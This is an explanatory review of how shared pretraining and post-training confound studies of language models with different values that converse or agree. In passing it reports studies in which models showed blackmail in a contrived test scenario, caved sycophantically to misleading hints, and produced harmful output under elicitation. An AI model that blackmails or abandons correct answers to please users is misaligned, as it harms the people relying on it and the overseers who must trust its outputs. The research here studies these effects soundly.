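# Shared pretraining as a confound in studies of how language models with different values interact

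## What is the problem?

Language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers now often let several of them exchange messages and observe whether they cooperate, argue or reach a common view. Some of these experiments pair models whose developers gave them different values. Shared pretraining complicates the results. Models from different companies learned from largely the same text, so two of them may agree because of that training. An experimenter who looks only at the final agreement can easily attribute it to the conversation.

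### How a model comes by its answers

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text drawn from across the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of general-purpose AI and its risks, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples, processed over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training, a later stage that uses less computation, shapes how the model behaves. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs and the training procedure rewards the kind they prefer. Developers may also train a model to follow a written set of principles.

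A value objective is the set of values that a developer intends to give a model through post-training. In a cross-value study, models with different value objectives interact while a researcher measures their agreement, cooperation or conflict. In weaker studies, the researcher only writes the values into the prompt (the instructions a model reads before it answers), without changing the model's training.

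Suppose a study uses two language models from different companies. One company has trained its model to favour whoever needs a resource most (the need model), and the other has trained its model to favour whoever contributed most (the merit model). A researcher writes several hundred dilemmas in which two parties must divide something, such as irrigation water between two farms or a budget between two laboratories. The models discuss each dilemma, and then each gives a final answer of "share equally" or "share unequally". They agree in 86% of the dilemmas, nearly always on equal shares.

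If two companies' language models compromise despite opposed ideas of fairness, the agreement may come from their shared pretraining rather than their discussion. Before either company added any values, both models were trained on much the same writing about fair shares, split bills and contested wills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers' disclosure about training data as limited and inconsistent, so researchers can seldom check how much the two corpora overlap.

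### Two routes to the same agreement

A model's prior is the answer it tends to give before it sees any other model's output. A common pretraining corpus shapes both models' priors, so the models can agree without any contact. They can also come to agree through conversation, since each model reads the other's argument and may revise its answer. A count of final agreements does not distinguish between these two causes.

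Epidemiologists face this kind of problem when they study the effect of an exposure (a drug, a habit) on an outcome (recovery, death). They worry about confounders, which *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* (Romo, Barcellini and colleagues, 2025) describes as common causes of the exposure and the outcome. In the imagined study, the exposure is what the merit model proposes and the outcome is the need model's final answer. In a dilemma for which ordinary writing overwhelmingly favours equal shares, the merit model proposes equal shares. The need model also ends at equal shares, but it would have done so whatever the merit model proposed. Over hundreds of dilemmas, the need model's answers follow the merit model's proposals closely, which looks a lot like persuasion.

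Let $X$ be the exposure and $Y_x$ the outcome that would follow if someone set the exposure to $x$. *On the Definition of a Confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) states that there is no confounding when $Y_x$ is statistically independent of $X$, if necessary after holding some set of earlier variables fixed. The imagined study fails this condition. Because the same corpus shaped both models, what the need model would answer under any given proposal is not independent of what the merit model in fact proposes.

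VanderWeele and Shpitser also reject the older textbook idea that a confounder is any earlier variable associated with both exposure and outcome, since controlling for some such variables creates bias. They count a variable as a confounder if it belongs to some minimal set of variables that suffices to remove the confounding, meaning that no smaller part of the set would do. Experimenters cannot change the internet text that went into the shared corpus, but if the corpus affects the final answers only through the models' priors, holding those priors fixed is enough to remove the confounding. They can observe a model's prior by querying it separately from the other models.

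### How much did the conversation add?

Suppose that each of two models, on its own, picks "share equally" in 90% of dilemmas, and that one model's choice in a particular dilemma doesn't help predict the other's. Both pick equal shares in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of cases, and both pick unequal shares in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they agree in 82% of cases without talking. If they agree in 86% after talking, the conversation added only 4 percentage points.

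The 82% is inherited agreement to the extent that the models' common lean towards equal shares comes from common training. The 4 points are the interaction effect, the change in the outcome caused by letting the models communicate. Silent agreement is high only when the lean is strong. If each model picks equal shares with probability $p$, silent agreement is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 50% when $p$ is 0.5, 58% when $p$ is 0.7 and 82% when $p$ is 0.9. Similar post-training, or a dilemma whose wording gives the answer away, can also produce a lean. Subtracting silent agreement removes the effects of all these sources together, so the difference measures what conversation added but does not show what caused the silent agreement.

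The calculation is an example of a null model, a statistical description of how much agreement to expect if the models were independent. Its estimate is reliable only if that assumption holds. Suppose each model still chooses equal shares in 90% of dilemmas, but both choose unequal shares in 3%, rather than the 1% expected by chance. Each model then departs from equal shares alone in 7% of dilemmas, so they disagree in 14% and agree in 86% before they interact, and the interaction effect disappears. This is a realistic worry. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when both models in a pair on one leaderboard were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance.

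Models can also agree without communicating when a task rewards it. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had more than 20 models play games that reward this kind of coordination. A player does well by finding the focal point, the option that stands out enough for the other player to pick it too. The models often matched or beat humans, but they consistently failed when a task required numerical common sense or culturally nuanced judgments of what stands out.

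A real study comes close to the imagined one. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models drawn from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate who was to blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an online forum. They chose the cases on which human commenters had disagreed most. The models appealed to different values, with GPT-4.1 leaning more on personal autonomy and honest communication and the other two on empathetic dialogue. In one version, both models gave a first verdict before seeing anything from their partner, and the pairs already agreed in 53% to 66% of cases. Up to three further rounds brought agreement in another 24.5% to 38.5% of cases. So between 58% and 73% of the final agreement, depending on the pair, existed before the models had any contact.

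Those later gains are much larger than 4 points, and it would be wrong to dismiss them as inherited from shared pretraining. But each debate stopped as soon as the models agreed, so the design could record when discussion produced agreement but not whether further discussion would have undone it.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists studied a version of this problem, called algorithmic monoculture, before anyone had language models talk to each other. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decisions rely on the same or similar algorithms, so their outputs and errors are correlated. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms hiring from one pool of candidates, each using either its own independent ranking or a more accurate algorithmic ranking available to both. They proved that each firm can rationally adopt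 the algorithm even though the two together end up with worse hires than if both had used their own rankings. This loss can arise in normal operation, without an unexpected shock.

The loss arises when the second firm chooses. If both firms use one list, the second hires the runner-up from a list whose errors have already affected the first choice, whereas an independent ranking would have assessed the candidates again. How much this matters depends on the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight bound on the welfare loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. For cross-value studies, the relevant part of these hiring models is that the errors are correlated, whether or not the correlation does harm.

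Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the term "algorithmic monoculture" from systems that use the same algorithm to systems that share components, such as training data. The term can therefore cover models from competing companies. They measured how often every system in a group fails the same person, and divided that by the rate expected if the failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means that shared failures are no more common than they would be by chance. (In the imagined study, the models choose unequal shares together in 3% of dilemmas, and the rate expected under independence is 1%, so the ratio is 3.) In the 2022 tests, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio. Building on one shared pretrained model did not always raise it, and the result depended heavily on how the researchers adapted the model to its task. A common origin is therefore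 a reason to suspect correlated answers, but the size of the correlation has to be measured.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) point out in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that applying to several firms with similar models may be closer to applying once. Similarly, a panel of models that all endorse equal shares may contain fewer separate opinions than it has members.

### Inherited positions and inherited update rules

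Besides starting positions, models can inherit from shared pretraining an update rule, a way of revising a position after reading what another model says. Similarly, two people raised in the same household may share both opinions about money and a habit of giving way when a relative raises their voice, though the shared habit shows only in an argument.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, separated the two in an equation. They showed a model the current opinions of a group and recorded how often it chose the first of two options. Let $m$ run from −1, when everyone holds the second option, to +1, when everyone holds the first. The probability of choosing the first option is then

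$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\}.$$

The term $h$ is the model's own bias, its starting position. The term $\beta$ is part of its update rule and measures how strongly the model follows the majority. With made-up values of $h = 0.2$ and $\beta = 2$, the model picks the first option 69% of the time in an evenly divided group. When 80% of the group holds the second option, it picks the first only 17% of the time, though its bias has not changed.

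Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, De Marzo and colleagues found that this one curve fitted almost every case once they rescaled it by $\beta$ and $h$. Both parameters differed between models, so the models share the form of the rule but not its strength. A good fit also doesn't prove that the rule came from the corpus.

*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead tested models on a choice about which they had no prior positions. Groups of 24 agents, mixing large, medium and small models from one family, chose among meaningless five-letter labels, so pretraining had given them no reason to prefer one. Each model's agents began with a memory full of that model's label, and as they spoke and listened in random pairs, the group drifted towards a single label. In all seven families, the most capable model's label won most often. Minegishi and colleagues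 attribute this to models amplifying whatever majority they find in their own memory, which larger models did more strongly.

They also say that knowledge from pretraining plays no role in the game. That is fair for positions, but training still played a role because it gave the models a tendency to pick up and continue a pattern, and that tendency decided the outcome.

Other evidence also shows that language models do not all update their opinions by the same rule. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) compared models with classical formulas in which a person moves towards a weighted average of other people's opinions. One version also pulls the person back towards their starting view. DeepSeek V3 followed the formulas closely, while Mistral Large had the worst fit.

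An inherited update rule is harder to detect than an inherited position. Researchers can find inherited positions by questioning each model alone, then subtract the agreement those positions produce. An update rule doesn't affect that baseline, because a model with no partner has nothing to respond to, so its effect remains in the 4 points left after the subtraction. Suppose both models learned from many written disputes to accept any proposal that is closer to equal shares. When the merit model drops its unequal split, the conversation did cause the change. But two models with value objectives quite different from these might have made the same move, in which case the 4 points would not be evidence about need and merit in particular.

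How readily a model changes its verdict also depends on whether the models answer simultaneously or in turn. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of dilemmas when the models answered simultaneously, but was the most conformist of the three models when they answered in turn. A researcher who measured its update rule under one arrangement would have predicted the wrong behaviour under the other. Researchers need comparisons designed to separate the effect of an inherited rule from the effect of the models' values.

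### It depends on the question

Whether shared pretraining is a confound depends on the research question. The claim that need and merit can be reconciled through discussion, for example, is a causal claim about how values interact. The models' shared training corpus could also explain such a result, as could a shared rule for how they update their answers during discussion. A narrower claim is that letting these two models talk raises their agreement. To test it, the researcher has to subtract the agreement the models show without talking, but doesn't need to control for the shared update rule, because that rule is part of how talking works.

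The source of the agreement doesn't matter to someone who only wants to forecast it. Suppose someone plans to let two companies' current models negotiate water rights and wants to know how often they will agree. The answer is 86% if the dilemmas resemble the real cases, whether or not the agreement comes from shared pretraining. Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021) argue in *Prediction or causality?* that confounding is not an appropriate concept in a study that only aims to predict. They give the example of a model that predicts death partly from medication use. The prediction may be good, but it would still be a mistake to stop taking the medication in order to live longer.

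In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2011) says that explanation and prediction are commonly confused, and counts from medicine support this. Ramspek and colleagues found the confusion in 46 of 180 observational studies, and Romo and colleagues found it in 32 of 40 papers on drug-resistant tuberculosis. Researchers studying models with different values make the same mistake when they measure how often current models agree and conclude that the different values are compatible.

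The forecast holds only for models that share pretraining as current ones do. If one company trains its next model on a very different corpus, or finds a kind of post-training that overwrites more of what the model learned in pretraining, the 86% figure would no longer describe the two models that will be negotiating.

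## What do models from different developers inherit in common, and does a different value objective overwrite it?

Developers published enough about their early models to show that their training data overlapped widely. They now publish very little, and older models have since generated a good part of the web text used to train new ones.

### Shared text

Most pretraining text comes from crawls of the web. The best known is Common Crawl, an archive that anyone can download. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) reviewed developers' technical papers and found five model families trained on subsets of it: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama, Google's PaLM, Microsoft's Phi and AI21's Jamba. Some developers start from a corpus that someone else has already filtered. For example, Meta trained the first Llama partly on C4, Google's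 cleaned version of Common Crawl.

GPT, Llama and PaLM also overlap in smaller sources, including Wikipedia and collections of books. Code and technical writing come from a few large sites, such as GitHub and Stack Exchange. The table shows how the developers of three well-documented model families disclosed less about their training data over time.

| Family | An early disclosure | A later disclosure |
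|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3: Common Crawl, WebText2, two book collections, Wikipedia | GPT-4: no information |
| Llama | Llama 1: Common Crawl, C4, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, Stack Exchange | Llama 4: public and licensed data, information from Meta's products and services |
| Phi | Phi-1.5: code, Stack Overflow, synthetic "textbooks" | 2024 release: public web data and model-written data |

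Vu and colleagues note that papers published after 2023 generally leave out what the training data contains, possibly because of copyright lawsuits. The evidence for overlap among current models is therefore indirect. In the documented families, developers reused old data and added new web text with each generation, and they probably still use the old data. Even so, two developers who both use Common Crawl may take different pages and filter them by different rules.

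### Text written by other models

Models from different companies also learn from each other's output. Vu and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that AI wrote up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. Developers who crawl the web again collect this text even if they don't intend to.

They modelled what happens next. Several companies each train a model on public data plus some private data of their own. At every later update, a company mixes its original data with new web text, which all the companies' models have written in equal parts. Let $\alpha$ be the weight on the new text. In a simplified case of their linear model, where every dataset covers the same inputs and sampling noise is left aside, the position of model $k$ after update $t$ is

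$$\theta_{k,t} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{k,0} + \alpha\,\bar{\theta}_{t-1},$$

where $\theta_{k,0}$ is its original position and $\bar{\theta}_{t-1}$ is the average of all the models one update earlier. The second term is the same for everyone, so the gap between any two models shrinks to $(1-\alpha)$ of its original size. With $\alpha = 0.4$, two models that began 10 points apart end up 6 points apart. The gap doesn't close any further because each company keeps reusing its own data. In experiments with real language models, Vu and colleagues found that this kind of training can pass on useful knowledge from other companies' private data, and can also make the models perform more alike on tasks they share.

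Developers also use models to prepare pretraining data on purpose. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) 

gives an example from Alibaba, which used its post-trained Qwen2 models to filter and balance the pretraining corpus of Qwen2.5, and to write some of it. The habits that one model picks up in post-training can thus enter the pretraining of the next.

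A model can inherit traits more directly by training on answers that another developer's model wrote. This usually happens in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the post-training stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Olmo 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from answers by Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. Closed developers don't publish comparable lists of the models whose outputs they use.

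Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a research update from June 2026, tested which traits a model picks up when it is trained on another model's answers. The team had three "teacher" models answer 10,000 of Olmo's training prompts. These were Gemini 3.1 Pro and two models from Chinese developers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The team then trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set of answers, and on Olmo's own. They measured traits including date confusion, in which a model doubts that the year is 2026, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both traits persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and largely disappeared when they came from the other sources. Gemini 3 Flash's scores moved in the same direction as its teacher's but did not match them.

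In 734 of the prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. Deleting these prompts did not remove the date confusion, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with Olmo's did. A model trained on another model's answers may therefore pick up an unwanted trait even if its developer filters out the examples that show it. However, the choice of teacher had much less effect on expressions of distress after repeated criticism.

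*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports that attempts to elicit harmful output from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B succeeded 11.4% of the time when the model was trained on its own answers and 26.2% when it was trained on answers from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Training on Sonnet's answers also made the model more useful. It clearly changed the model's behaviour, but these results don't show that the model became more like Sonnet.

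Developers may also share preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers that teach a model what people like. Many open projects use the same few sets, such as UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value Drifts* that models often write the answers in such sets and an off-the-shelf reward model often scores them. Companies keep their fine-tuning data private, so there is no count of how many use the same sets.

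### The component-sharing hypothesis

Bommasani and colleagues proposed and tested the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that if deployed systems share components, such as training data or a pretrained model, their outcomes will become more homogeneous, with more people failed by every system. Their tests supported this for shared data but gave mixed results for shared pretrained models.

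The experiments with mixed results adapted a shared model to their tasks in several ways, including fine-tuning, which changes the model's internal weights, and linear probing, which leaves the model as it is and trains only a small final layer on top. Linear probing consistently produced more homogeneous outcomes, for both images and text. If the same holds for values, a light adjustment will preserve more of what the models inherit in common than a heavy one.

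Systems can also agree without sharing anything, because some cases are hard or easy for all of them. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that the difficulty of individual examples partly explains why systems fail on the same ones. But difficulty is hard to separate from shared training, because the same gap in every system's training data can make an example hard. The irrigation dilemmas in the imagined study have this problem too. If nearly every model chooses equal shares for a given dilemma, the reason may be the dilemma itself, the training corpus, or both, since the corpus may favor equal shares because the people who wrote it found the dilemma easy.

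### Values that come with the base model

Post-training is supposed to add a developer's values to what the model learned in pretraining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a reward model to score answers in place of human judges. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well. Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model, so it may already have values before it is trained on human preferences.

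Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such values in ten leading open reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary as an answer, then ranked the tokens from best answer to worst. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

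They linked words to values using word lists that psychologists had validated. One list has 263 words for agency, which means pursuing individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which means forming relationships ("love", "friends"). Another has 2,040 words for authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when they were asked for the worst thing, which suggests that the rankings reflect more than word frequency. On the second word list, Gemma-based models ranked care words higher for the best thing and lower for the worst, as expected, but the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity words did not reverse.

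The study measures how the families differ, so it is easy to miss how much they have in common. The agency and communion differences were of medium size, between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. Two bell curves that far apart overlap by more than 80%. Among the ten top-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33, so both families had more communion words than agency words.

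Christian and colleagues then traced the difference back. They compared the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma models gave to 82 agency and communion nouns, and found the same split both in the versions with post-training and in the base models. They also scored every token by how much more probable one model made it than the other. If $p$ is a token's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama, the score is

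$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p).$$

The first factor excludes junk tokens that neither model would produce. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

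To test whether preference data could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then levelled off without closing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data narrowed the gap further, and they estimate that mitigating it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. But 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between Qwen and either Llama or Gemma. Another team's reward models, trained on more than 630,000 pairs with a method that preserves more of the original model, still showed a striking difference.

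The evidence is limited to one-word answers, and ranking "Love" over "Freedom" is quite different from making a decision about irrigation water. The retraining also started from models that Meta and Google had already post-trained, so the starting gap did not come entirely from pretraining. Still, the base models show a matching split, which makes pretraining the likely origin.

The result supports the worry about inherited agreement in cross-value studies, because some effects of pretraining persist even after training on a good deal of preference data. But these effects differ between developers, so it is too simple to treat all models as products of the same internet text. If a researcher trains a Llama model to favour need and a Gemma model to favour merit, a conflict between them could come from either the base models or the value objectives.

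### Why the starting model persists

Even a perfect reward model would not erase the starting point. In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model earns reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. Christian and colleagues give the solution, written here with $\lambda$ for the strength of the reward relative to the penalty:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\lambda\, r(x,y)\big).$$

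Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The old probability remains in the formula as a factor.

In a made-up example, the need model and the merit model both start out choosing "share equally" 90% of the time, or odds of 9 to 1. Each company's reward favours an unequal split by $\lambda \Delta r = 1$, though for different reasons. The odds fall by a factor of $e \approx 2.72$, to about 3.3 to 1, and both models still choose equal shares 77% of the time. If their choices are otherwise independent, they agree in 64% of dilemmas before they talk, down from 82%. For each model to choose equal shares only half the time, the reward would have to be more than twice as strong ($\ln 9 \approx 2.2$).

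Experiments that swap fine-tuning data between models also find traces of the original pretrained model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two instruction datasets, with three runs per combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%, and compared the answers.

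Models that shared a pretrained model had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no grouping, sorting by pretrained model scored 0.104 and sorting by instruction data scored 0.028, against 0.014 for random groups. All of these scores are low, so the groups overlap a lot. In a finer comparison using thousands of individual scenarios, both had a statistically significant effect, and pretraining again scored higher (0.066 against 0.034). Itzhak and colleagues saw the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

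Anchoring is a reaction to something the model has just read, so it is closer to an update rule than to an opinion. This is some evidence that models can inherit update rules from pretraining and that different base models inherit different ones.

### What post-training changes

Other work gives post-training a much larger role. Bhatia and colleagues asked four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at regular intervals during post-training, and sampled five answers to each question. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic, and agreed with human checkers on 92% of a sample. The researchers defined a model's value on a topic as its average probability of each stance, and its drift as the change in that probability between two points in training.

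Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the models' answers quickly. When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 within the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, that probability rose by only 0.01, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Neither dataset was meant to teach values, but the shifts match their content, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

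The next stage, learning from preference pairs, had a much smaller effect. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, which slightly understates them, since one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the small effect to common preference sets, in which the better and worse answers differ more in style than in stance, so a model can learn little about values from them. They tested this by writing 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a value and the other opposed it. The effect then depended on the algorithm. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which penalises departures from the starting model, left support on immigration almost unchanged. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised it by 0.53 when the training favoured support, but moved the model only partway towards opposition when the training favoured opposition.

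Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports a similar result at a much larger scale. The researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On a range of safety tests, these models' results closely resembled those of the released models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

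Itzhak and colleagues and Bhatia and colleagues may appear to disagree about whether pretraining or SFT matters more because they measured different things. A model can easily learn a stated opinion on immigration from examples, but nobody writes examples of a slight pull towards a number in the prompt, so fine-tuning affects that pull less. Bhatia and colleagues also deliberately left pretraining out of their study, so their results show that SFT can change a model's stance, but not how much of the old stance remains.

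How long the new values last is also uncertain. According to *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), models that learn safe behaviour during pretraining keep it better under later fine-tuning than models that learn it only in post-training. By contrast, in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), safety training survived a later round of training for helpfulness, contrary to the trend in earlier work. The starting model also matters. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), the same safety examples helped a DeepSeek-based model more than IBM's Granite, so two models given the same value objective may not absorb it equally.

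### Post-training as a source of agreement

Post-training can also make models more alike, as an older study shows clearly. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, had models review 742 books and compared the results with human reviews from the website Goodreads. They counted the books whose reviews were almost uniformly positive:

| Reviewer | Books with almost uniformly positive reviews |
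|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna (Llama 2 after SFT) | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 chat version (after human feedback) | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The base model was about as critical as the people whose writing it had presumably learned from, and the enthusiasm appeared only after pretraining. If someone had asked GPT-4 and the chat version of Llama 2 whether a book was good, the two companies' models would have strongly agreed, but not because of their shared corpus.

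Update rules can come from post-training in the same way. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* measured how often models abandon an answer they know because the prompt contains a misleading hint, such as a suggestion from the user. The rate was 5.3% in base models and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. The internal pattern behind this behaviour was already weakly present in the base models, and post-training amplified it three- to fivefold. If most developers' fine-tuning has this effect, their models will give way more easily in conversation, whatever values they are supposed to hold. In a cross-value study, that could look like willingness to compromise.

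This means "shared pretraining" may not be an accurate name for the confound. To attribute the silent agreement to the pretraining corpus, a researcher has to check that the agreement was already present in the base models.

### How strong is the treatment?

In a cross-value study, the value objective is the treatment, and the study can be uninformative if that treatment changes the models too little. The evidence suggests that the size of the change varies enormously with the training method. SFT on examples that take clear stances can shift a model's stated opinions a long way, while training on ordinary preference pairs may hardly shift them, even if the company describes it as teaching the model its values.

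A persona prompt is probably weaker still, though the evidence is thin. Wu and colleagues also asked the models to write their reviews as a particular person. For the chat version of Llama 2, the share of books with almost uniformly positive reviews fell from 82.1% to 58.1%, less than a third of the way back to the base model's share. For GPT-3.5 it fell from 100% to 98.9%, and for GPT-4 to 97.6%. These are old models, and a persona is not quite a value objective. Newer models may follow such instructions more faithfully. But a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever the model learned in training remains available in situations the prompt doesn't cover.

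A study that uses prompts to create a "need" agent and a "merit" agent may therefore be pairing two copies of the same model that differ only in their instructions. If they reach a compromise, that is little evidence that two models with deeply different values would. Researchers can at least check beforehand how much the prompts change the agents' answers by giving each agent the dilemmas on its own. If the two agents already give the same answers, there is no conflict of values for the conversation to resolve.

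## How alike are the answers of models that have never met?

Researchers have put the same questions to hundreds of models separately and compared the answers. Models from different developers usually agree more often than a simple calculation of chance predicts. The excess is harder to interpret because its size depends on what the researcher counts as chance.

### Shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on many factual questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly, and checked whether the models gave the same wrong answer. They took their data from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 harder questions, most with ten options.

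The 60% agreement mentioned earlier is the average on Helm, compared with a third expected by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Agreement exceeded the chance rate for every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and for 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to see which pairs of models agreed most on errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture raised it by 7.6 points. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the regression accounted for such links. On Helm, it predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 points on Helm. A researcher who pairs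 the strongest models of two rival companies may therefore choose two whose errors are especially alike.

The chance rates assume that a model that errs is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. But some wrong options are more tempting than others, often because exam writers intend it. Suppose three quarters of the models that err pick one wrong option, and an eighth pick each of the other two. Two models that err independently then give the same wrong answer in 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² ≈ 59% of cases, which is almost exactly the Helm average. So the average alone doesn't show that the models have anything in common, because the questions could produce that much agreement.

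Tempting wrong options can't easily explain the most extreme pairs, though. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both missed about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, but a match this close is hard to explain without some common origin. A study that uses models from two companies has therefore not necessarily used two separately developed models.

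### Similarity beyond accuracy

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a measure that uses all the questions, including those the models get right.

The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the average chance, over all questions, that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. To find this chance for one question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, then add up the products. Working with probabilities avoids treating two models as opposites when one is 51% sure of an answer and the other 49%.

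They compare this with the agreement of two independent models that are equally accurate. If every question has $K$ options, and $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct one, then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{K-1}, \qquad \text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

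Suppose both models give the correct answer an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions. Independent models would agree on 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 52% of questions. If the observed agreement is 64%, CAPA is 0.12/0.48 = 0.25, which means the agreement is a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree only as often as independent models would.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models were more alike on both benchmarks, and in all 14 subjects of one of them. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding but is not fully independent confirmation, since both teams drew on the same leaderboard.

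The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models (those post-trained to follow instructions) than among base models. In a small comparison of models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, CAPA was 0.04 between the base versions of Falcon3 and Llama 3.1, and 0.17 between their instruction-tuned versions. For Falcon3 and Mistral, the figures were 0.02 and 0.16. Goel and colleagues suggest that the developers may have used similar instruction data. These are only a few models, but if the result is typical, much of the similarity between different developers' finished models appears after pretraining, as it did with the book reviews in the previous section.

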